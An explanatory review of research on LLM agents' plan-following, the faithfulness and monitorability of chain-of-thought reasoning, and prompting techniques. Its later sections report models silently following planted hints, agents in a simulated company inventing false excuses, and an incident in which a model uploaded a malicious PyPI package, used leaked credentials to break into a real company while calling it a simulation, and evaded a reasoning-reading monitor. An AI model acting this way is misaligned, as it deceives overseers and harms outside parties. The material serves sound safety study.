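Without the plan, each model also solved between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed to solve with the plan, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after Liu and colleagues allowed for chance. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan wrote an incorrect reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect that the models had seen some of these fixes in training. If so, the plan led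 the agent away from an answer it could have recalled.

Chance affected the results throughout this study. Over three runs with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini had the same result every time on 401 of the 500 issues, while R1 did so on only 287. V3 solved 196 issues with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one, but the gain disappeared on the issues where its results had been consistent.

Liu and colleagues report that repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents solve more issues. But compliance on solved issues stayed at 0.75 for GPT-5 mini and 0.92 for Devstral-small, rose from 0.83 to 0.85 for V3, and fell from 0.76 to 0.71 for R1. If reminders help, they probably do so in a way the scores don't measure. The scores record only the first time each phase occurs, so an agent that validates its first patch but not the next three loses no points. A reminder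 could get the agent to validate those later patches without changing its score.

The agents followed the plan less closely on harder problems. On 31 issues from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, compliance fell by 13% on average, and the agents often alternated between navigating and patching without ever validating. Liu and colleagues chose issues that at least one model had solved with the standard plan, so this sample can't fairly show which plan works best on hard problems.

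### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent might follow a plan more faithfully if it wrote the plan itself. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. The tasks came from AlfWorld, SWE-bench Verified, and two benchmarks of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena.

Before acting, the model chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed sequence, a sequence that it would revise as it went, a hierarchy of subgoals, or a set of alternatives to compare. It wrote the plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its input. A program matched the plan's steps to the model's actions and counted the plan as followed only if every step it could check occurred in the plan's order, though the model could take other actions in between.

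The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent kept its plan, overall and by number of plan steps.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| AlfWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| AlfWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
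| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

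Oota and colleagues give a range of 22% to 45% for the results outside WebArena, but this excludes Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. In most of these settings, agents broke most of the plans they had just written, and they rarely kept to long ones.

Agents keep fewer long plans partly because long plans have more steps at which they can deviate. An agent with an 80% chance of keeping each step will keep 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's results in AlfWorld fall at about this rate up to seven steps, so they don't show that it loses track of longer plans. Gemma's results fall much more steeply, but its longer plans were also of a different kind. It kept 49.4% of its revisable sequences, which averaged 4.3 steps, and 0.8% of its hierarchies, which averaged 10.

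The rule for keeping a plan is also too strict for some plans. A plan declared as a revisable sequence allows the later steps to change, and DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 chose this kind for most AlfWorld tasks. If an agent with such a plan finds that a cabinet is empty and changes its next step, it is still following the plan.

The rule fits sets of alternatives even worse, though the agents seldom chose them. In one AlfWorld run, the agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away. It wrote one route for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. It looked in the fridge, found the tomato on the countertop and took it to the microwave. These steps were sensible, but it then repeatedly opened, closed and examined the microwave, and the run ended before it reached the garbage can. An agent that succeeds by one route has no reason to carry out the other, so a program that looks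 for every step in order will count even a success as a broken plan.

People also found it hard to judge whether an agent had followed its plan. Two people who examined 100 AlfWorld runs agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, but matching errors are unlikely to account for all the broken plans.

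### Making the agent keep its plan

Oota and colleagues also wrote software to enforce each kind of plan. For a fixed sequence, the software gives the model one step at a time and doesn't let it replan. For a revisable sequence, it prompts the model after each step to decide whether the remaining steps should change. For a hierarchy, one call to the model divides the task into subgoals, and further calls work on them. For a set of alternatives, the software carries out each plan from a fresh start, and a model then judges which attempt was best.

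In their most striking result, DeepSeek-V4's success rate in AlfWorld rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with enforcement. The table shows the success rates for this comparison, in percent. The third to sixth rows use the same kind of plan for every task, regardless of what the model would have chosen.

| AlfWorld condition | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
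| Written plan, not enforced | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
| Fixed sequence, enforced | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Revisable sequence, enforced | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Hierarchy, enforced | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Alternatives, each carried out | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |
| Model's own choice of kind, enforced | 72.1 | 66.7 | 56.0 |

The 92% comes from trying about three plans per task and choosing the best attempt. Extra attempts alone don't explain it, because the ordinary agent reached only 52.6% with three attempts and the same judge, and would have reached 60.0% if the judge had always identified a successful attempt. Comparing several complete attempts is different from keeping to a plan. It also requires an environment that the software can reset, and an agent that has deleted a customer's files can't return to the state before the deletion.

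When the software enforced the kind of plan that DeepSeek-V4 had chosen itself, success rose to 72.1%, which is a fairer estimate of what enforcement adds. The fixed sequence, the strictest form of enforcement, helped least, adding 7.6 points for DeepSeek-V4 and one point for Qwen3.6. It helped Gemma far more, but Gemma did so badly in the ordinary loop, even without a plan, that the loop may have been the problem.

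The agents also succeeded without finishing their plans. With the enforced hierarchy, DeepSeek-V4 completed its whole plan on 37.1% of AlfWorld tasks but succeeded on 84.0%. On SWE-bench, it completed the whole plan on 0.5% of issues and solved 44.2%. So the hierarchy probably helps in some way other than getting the agent to complete its plan, perhaps by giving the model a smaller task in each call. It also uses more tokens, though Oota and colleagues found that token use was not closely related to success.

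Enforcement helped less on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 solved 38.4% of the issues with no plan, 36.0% with an unenforced plan and 41.5% when the software enforced the model's own choice. On WebArena, it scored 46.0% with its choice enforced and 47.2% with an unenforced plan.

One reason is that the models were bad at choosing which kind of plan to use. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, success stayed about the same. For DeepSeek-V4 in AlfWorld, the shuffled choices would have given 74.5%, compared with 72.1% for the real ones. The model's choices therefore contained no detectable information about what a particular task needed. Plans that looked good also didn't reliably lead to success. When another model rated the quality of the AlfWorld plans, the correlation between its ratings and success never exceeded 0.181.

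### How people use plans

People also depart from their plans, so a broken plan does not by itself show that an agent plans unlike a person. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (a 1985 report, published as a book in 1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman rejected the view that the structure of a plan matches the structure of the action. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to see it. A plan is likewise "a simplification or sketch of action", useful only because people can look at their circumstances and work out what it refers to.

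Suchman regarded people's plans as resources for action and denied that plans control what people do. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Lucy Suchman* quotes her example of taking a canoe through rapids, where the plan is meant to orient the canoeist, not to get the canoe through.

Written instructions at work have the same limits. Suchman (1983) observed office staff carrying out a procedure for auditing the bills a company had to pay. She argued that part of the job is working out what such a procedure means in a particular case. A coding agent's prompt is similar, since "reproduce the bug" doesn't specify which test to write or how to recognize a bad one.

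Agre and Chapman (1989), in *What Are Plans For*, drew a related distinction within AI between a plan as a program, which an agent executes, and a plan as communication, which an agent has to interpret as a person interprets instructions in ordinary language. Chapman later recalled in *AI Magazine* that AI researchers had taken for granted that activity results from creating and executing plans, until several of them independently concluded in 1985 that activity doesn't require plans.

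A plan in a prompt is an instruction in ordinary language, while software that enforces a fixed sequence makes the plan more like a program. On the communication view, GPT-5 mini used its plan sensibly when it skipped reproduction on easy bugs. Devstral-small did not patch first even when the plan called for it, which is harder to defend in this way. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents override a poor order in favour of one that works better, and reproducing a bug before fixing it is usually wise. But Devstral-small used the same order with the standard plan, the reordered plan and no plan, which looks more like a habit than a response to particular bugs.

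### Acting without looking

Suchman's traveller can leave the map behind because she can see the terrain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) measured how often agents look at their environment. The researchers wrote 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels by truck and plane, and finding suitable beds for hospital patients. The model received each task in English. Each task also had a description, hidden from the model, in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A program could use this description to determine whether each action was possible, whether the agent had reached the goal, and whether any plan could succeed.

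The study tested four models in 1,800 runs. In the offline runs, the model had to write a complete plan. In the online runs, it acted through tools that either reported the current state or changed it. A single impossible action made an offline plan invalid and ended an online run.

Every model did worse acting online than planning offline. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 57.5% when it just gave a plan. Online, as a ReAct agent, it solved 40.0%, the best online result of any model. Acting online should be at least as easy as planning offline, because an agent can retrieve the whole task with four calls, write the same plan it would have written offline, and carry it out step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent that does this will score at least as well as it would offline, and they allowed enough calls for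 it.

The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the prompt advised them to check when unsure. In 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never checked it. About two thirds of the online runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. But the lack of checking can't explain why the agents did worse online, since a model that plans offline can't check either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to actions one at a time before they had a complete plan. The researchers compare them to "bold" agents, a term from earlier research for agents that carry out their plans without reconsidering.

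The agents also rarely gave up. Ten of the tasks were impossible, for example because the only truck in the destination city was missing. The models recognized this in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 were on one simple task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 runs. They showed little of the readiness to reconsider that Bratman expected of a rational planner.

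Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately used two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 2.0 Flash, older models that were not trained to reason at length. They ran each combination of model, method and task only once. Newer reasoning models might check the state more often and recognize more of the impossible tasks.

Having the same model review each action before the agent took it did not help. The reviewer had only the information the agent had and couldn't check the state independently. Impossible actions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks with the reviewer and 67% without it. Another 15% of the reviewed runs ran out of calls because each rejected proposal used one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a separate program check each action against the rules of the task and block the impossible ones. This would alert the agent to its mistake before any harm was done and leave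 it free to change its plan. They did not test whether the agents would then recover.

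## What readers can learn from an agent's written reasoning

A program that checks each action can stop an agent from doing something impossible, but it doesn't show why the agent tried. Developers usually look for the explanation in the agent's written reasoning. To test whether the written reasoning contains that explanation, researchers have mostly used versions of the stocking experiment in which the influence is a hint in the prompt.

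### Hints that models use without mentioning them

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues planted in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models also often did not mention hints they had used.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A model answers a question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researchers count it as influenced and check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. They collected 10,276 influenced answers across 498 questions, 12 models and six types of hint. The hint probably didn't cause some of these switches, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and in those cases the reasoning had no influence to acknowledge.

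*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 12 open models. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, its written reasoning contained words related to the hint but its final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. The final answer therefore mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion in both places 58.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of hint. The share of cases in which the hint appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

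Counting words in this way can overcount disclosures, because a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, used another language model as a judge instead. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gave each one 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least half of its earlier attempts. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata next to the question, and the judge decided whether the reasoning referred to it or relied on it.

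All eleven models chose the planted answer more often than they did without a hint, and often without acknowledging it. Dhoot and colleagues measured this as

Δ = (share of answers that follow the hint silently) − (share that match it when there is no hint)

GPT-5.5 adopted a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning on 38% of the questions, even though it could usually answer them correctly. The rate was only 3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron. GPT-5.5 left hints out of its reasoning more than any other model, but it followed them only moderately often. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints and was in the middle of the group for leaving them out.

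GPT-5.5's figure is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' raw reasoning. If the judge read a summary, the raw text may have mentioned the hint and the summary may have dropped it.

Dhoot and colleagues also tested OLMo-3, an open model with public copies from several training stages. After the stage in which it learned from examples of reasoning, it followed 19% of hints and left 43% of those unacknowledged, after a correction for chance. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata indicated a different one, and openly switched to that. In one response it chose B because of the metadata and added, "but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, it followed 15% of hints but left 57% of those unacknowledged. It tended to construct an argument for the planted answer and present it as its own insight.

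In the finished version of OLMo-3, the reasoning still mentioned the planted metadata in 76% of the cases the judge counted as unacknowledged. For example, the model might discuss the success rate listed in the metadata and then present the planted answer as the result of its own calculation. A keyword search would have counted this as a mention of the hint.

### When a model has to write out the work

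Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that such experiments test a case where the written reasoning isn't needed. A model can adopt a planted answer in a single step, so the text may only justify a choice the model has already made, as sometimes happened with the tool calls. If using a hint requires a long calculation, the model has to write out the calculation, and a reader can see it.

They tested this on Google's Gemini models with hints that had to be decoded. Dhoot and colleagues used a version in which the prompt might give the planted answer as (X + D) mod 4, counting the letters from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. With hints like this, silent following fell close to the no-hint level in most of the eleven models, and GPT-5.5's Δ fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many hints, but it almost always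 decoded them in its text.

This is good evidence that difficult reasoning shows up in what a model writes, though there are two possible explanations. A model might be unable to decode the hint without writing out the steps, or it might be less likely to follow a hint once it has spelled it out. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

It is also difficult to tell which tasks a model has to work out in writing. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost in decoding hints when it had to answer immediately. Some hints required multiplying two large numbers and finding the remainder after division by 4. Most models needed to write out their reasoning to decode these, but Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 percentage points when it answered immediately. These hints are easier than they look, because the remainder depends only on the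 last two digits of each number.

Models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. For every combination of model and hint type, the rate of following the hint silently was 30% or less. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing it out a habit. If so, readers can learn more from current models' written reasoning than they could if models wrote out only what they needed to, but they can't assume that future models will share the habit.

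A model may also need to write in order to reach its answer and still leave out something that affected it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, demonstrated this with a medical task. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a description of a patient. Bürger and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's reasoning and diagnosis 1,000 times with the fact and 1,000 times without it, repeating this to get independent estimates. They then calculated

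R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it. If the fact raises the share from 40% to 50%, R is 0.2, so the fact must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. The reasoning should then mention its influence at least that often.

To ensure that the model needed to write, Bürger and colleagues used only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis immediately. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning sometimes listed these facts but almost never used them. The researchers found similar omissions for age and sex in a second medical task.

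The researchers also tested whether the facts affected the answer only after the model had finished reasoning. They took reasoning written without the fact, cut it off where the model had settled on a diagnosis, added the fact to the prompt, and had the model answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So both facts apparently worked mainly by changing what the model wrote, yet a reader could study that text without learning of their influence.

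No explanation can list every influence, so Bürger and colleagues counted only facts that changed the share of correct diagnoses by more than eight percentage points in more than five patients with the same condition. But they can't say which individual diagnoses a fact influenced, and they tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters.

The results look less contradictory if readers distinguish, as Bürger and colleagues do, between why a model acted, what steps it took, and what it did or is about to do. Hint experiments test the first. For the last, Bürger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which programs that read the written reasoning were highly reliable at catching advanced models cheating on coding tasks. An agent that cheats on a hard coding task usually has to work out how, and is likely to do so in writing, but a model making a diagnosis has less need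 to write down that the patient's sex influenced it. Written reasoning may therefore predict an agent's next action fairly well while giving an incomplete account of why the agent took it.

### What readers make of the text

Ordinary users often can't see the text these studies examined. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) add in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a product may hide the reasoning entirely, have a smaller model summarise it, or display only labels such as "planning" or "evaluating". They argue that this presentation can make an answer seem more transparent than it is, but report no experiment of their own.

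Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such texts affect people in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian entrance exam for engineering schools. The participants knew the basics of the subjects but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

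The participants were divided into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument written afterwards for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The table gives the percentage of right and wrong answers that each group accepted, and the percentage of its judgements that were correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
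|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their data support only part of this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw none, but they accepted wrong answers at the same rate. The summary slightly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. Only the one-sided argument raised it, by about four points, which could easily be due to chance because each group made only around 100 judgements of wrong answers.

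The reasoning also failed in another way, since people who read it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and it may have persuaded some of them. When participants rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. But people may also call a text helpful because they have already accepted its conclusion. The study was meant to take about 20 minutes, so participants probably skimmed R1's long reasoning.

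Judging whether an answer is right is different from judging how the model reached it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can tell which steps mattered. They stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of their solutions to mathematics problems and had them finish the solution 50 times from that point. The importance of a step a, following the text s, is

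A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the probability of reaching the original final answer from the text before the step, and Q is that probability after the step is added. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that Q and V differ by more than 0.1.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and a reader couldn't tell from those two sentences alone which doubt would change the probability of its final answer. The first was about the problem setup, and that probability didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of point A, where the model found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

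The readers in this study were language models acting as judges. Only about 2% of the steps in the main tests were consequential, and even the best untrained judge was poor at finding them, scoring about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training the judges on measured examples helped, but mainly with wrong solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with a wrong final answer, compared with 8% to 16% in correct solutions. Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes are easier to recognize than the steps that lead to a correct answer. Wrong solutions also often went wrong at the step where the model stated its final answer, which is easy to find.

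Part of the judges' failure comes from how the study defines importance, which is by how much writing a step down changes the probability of the answer. A calculation the model would carry out almost every time hardly changes that probability, even if the answer depends on it. A judge that flags such a step is right about the mathematics but gets no credit. Du and colleagues defend the definition because it measures what a step added to what the model was already likely to do. They didn't test human readers, and most of the solutions came from models with their long reasoning mode turned off.

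The same method shows how a hint affects a model's written reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 stories in which readers strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. In the other 85%, no sentence measurably affected the verdict, including any that mentioned the hint.

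### A real internet described as a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a practice target to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that the agent had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

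In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. At one point it wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". It next wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as actors in the exercise.

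Anthropic had reported three of the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

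To test the earlier explanation, investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described the results as real after only 1% of actions (three in total), called them part of the simulation after 72%, and ignored the question after 27%. Anthropic concludes that the model could recognize the evidence but that its situation biased it.

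These two percentages are not entirely comparable. The copies had to answer a direct question about each result, while the original model's comments were unprompted. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including a false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a reason to expect a simulation. Even so, a careful agent would have reconsidered as the evidence accumulated, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

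The investigators then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to uploading the package, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. These signs changed the model's reasoning far more than its behaviour. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, while the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When the investigators instead added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

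The investigators also paused the transcript and asked the model whether it could be affecting real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the upload, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it could. By the time it published the package, almost none did. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

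Anthropic infers that the model reasoned in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly, and it doubts that the model's stated confidence was entirely genuine. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Using tools that translate activations into words, it found signs of "this is real" at 19% of the actions where the text mentioned a simulation, but the tools' output can be made up, and Anthropic calls the result inconclusive. The company was investigating its own models and relied heavily on language models to classify the answers. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and arranged for METR, an evaluation group, to investigate independently.

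The other cases show that written reasoning can be a better guide to what an agent will do. An unnamed research model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether its internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped every time if they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never if the statement was that the internet was simulated. For this model, written statements about what was real strongly affected what it did next.

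Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website, but it treated the site as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. When the site carried a notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model interacted with it fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were only reading. The model's reasoning correctly indicated that its behaviour did not depend on the site being fake, but it almost never mentioned permission, and a reader would have had to notice that omission.

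### Internal text and tool calls

Mythos 5's statement that PyPI was simulated changed nothing outside the model, like a think step in the household game. But when the model uploaded the package, other people's computers installed it. Other systems respond to a tool call, and the agent can't undo the call by reconsidering. The call and its result also record what happened without relying on the agent's interpretation.

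In this case, the record shows that the model spent hundreds of actions trying to register email accounts and find a phone number. It also tried to use login details for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Anthropic says that these actions are unlikely to be part of such an exercise and are consistent with the model knowing it was on the real internet. They are also consistent with the model having convinced itself that it was in a very elaborate simulation. Readers can't tell from the record which is true, but they can establish what the model did to others and that it didn't stop to check.

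A reader who has both the reasoning and the record may give the reasoning too much weight. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through one of its monitoring programs, which uses a language model to detect dangerous behaviour. The program flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcript included the written reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led the program to classify them as allowed. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

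The research model's transcript gave the opposite result. The monitor flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. When the monitor saw only the tool calls and results, it flagged nothing, possibly because they didn't show clearly that the systems belonged to outsiders. So removing the reasoning can also hide the most important information in a transcript.

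Agents also write messages to other people in ordinary language, but they send these through a tool, and others act on them. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) compared such messages with agents' private reasoning. In its simulated company, agents for two employees, Alice and Carol, had to assign work in a shared channel, and one of the women had to work with Bob. Both had privately told colleagues that they wanted to avoid him because of harassment. The agents had instructions to keep such information confidential, but another agent kept asking for reasons.

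Of 140 agents running on open models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. In 107 of these cases, the agent defended its position with a false claim, such as one about who was better suited to a task, or presented a true but minor consideration as its real reason. Taraz and colleagues could read the raw reasoning only for the open models. In that reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against what they were about to claim, then concluded that the claim wasn't false. Someone reading the private reasoning could therefore have found evidence against the excuse that a colleague reading only the channel would not have seen.

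## From "think step by step" to current prompting advice

Most people who write prompts know the idea that models plan like people from practical advice, and the best-known advice is to add "Let's think step by step." In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put this sentence after a question, let the model continue, then gave the model its own text back and asked for the answer. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

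Part of the rationale came from how people think. A few months earlier, when Wei and colleagues introduced exemplars with written reasoning, they asked readers to consider their own way of solving a word problem, which is usually to break it into steps. Kojima and colleagues described such problems as system 2 tasks, psychology's term for tasks that need slow, deliberate thought.

They also compared different phrases on MultiArith, and those results suggest a simpler explanation.

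| Text after the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| No such phrase, immediate answer | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

"First," did almost as well as the full sentence. It doesn't mention thinking, but text that starts with "First," usually goes on to a first step. "Let's think" mentions thinking explicitly but did much worse. So the phrases seem to have helped to the extent that they made a worked solution likely to follow. The step-by-step phrase didn't help on commonsense questions, where there is less to work out.

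### Plans and deep breaths

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 100 answers that a later OpenAI model gave to GSM8K problems when prompted with the step-by-step phrase. They attributed 7 wrong answers to calculation errors, 12 to missing steps and 27 to misunderstanding the problem. They then wrote a prompt that asks the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. These are the first three stages of the advice that the mathematician George Pólya gave students in 1945, although Wang, Xu and colleagues said they wrote the prompt to address the missing steps.

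Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, with added instructions to pick out the relevant quantities and calculate carefully, reached 76.7%. The longer version reduced missing-step errors from 12 to 7, but misunderstanding errors stayed at 27. A student who stopped to understand each problem would presumably misunderstand fewer. The prompt seems to have made the solutions more complete without improving the model's understanding of the questions.

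A language model wrote the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which sounds even more like advice to a nervous student. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had one model write instructions for another. The first model's prompt included earlier instructions with their scores, along with a few sample problems. A program scored the new instructions on training problems and added the best ones to that prompt. The "deep breath" instruction scored highest for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, with 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction.

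The search did not rely on a theory of why a phrase should work. With the same model, "Break this down." scored 79.9% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. A sentence that combined the latter with the step-by-step phrase scored 49.4%, lower than either. If the model had responded to these sentences as a person would, such similar requests should not have produced such different scores. Bhambri and colleagues later used this phrase as their placebo thought.

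### Exemplars with bad reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether a model needs the working in its examples to be right, as a person does. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35, leaving 39. The normal version adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35. The invalid version finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

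Prompts whose examples contained invalid reasoning kept 80% to 90% of the performance of prompts with valid examples. Performance suffered more when the reasoning was irrelevant to the question or its steps were out of order. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that logically invalid examples improved performance nearly as much as valid ones, on tasks chosen because they had been difficult for earlier models. It also found logical errors in examples that earlier studies had used with good results.

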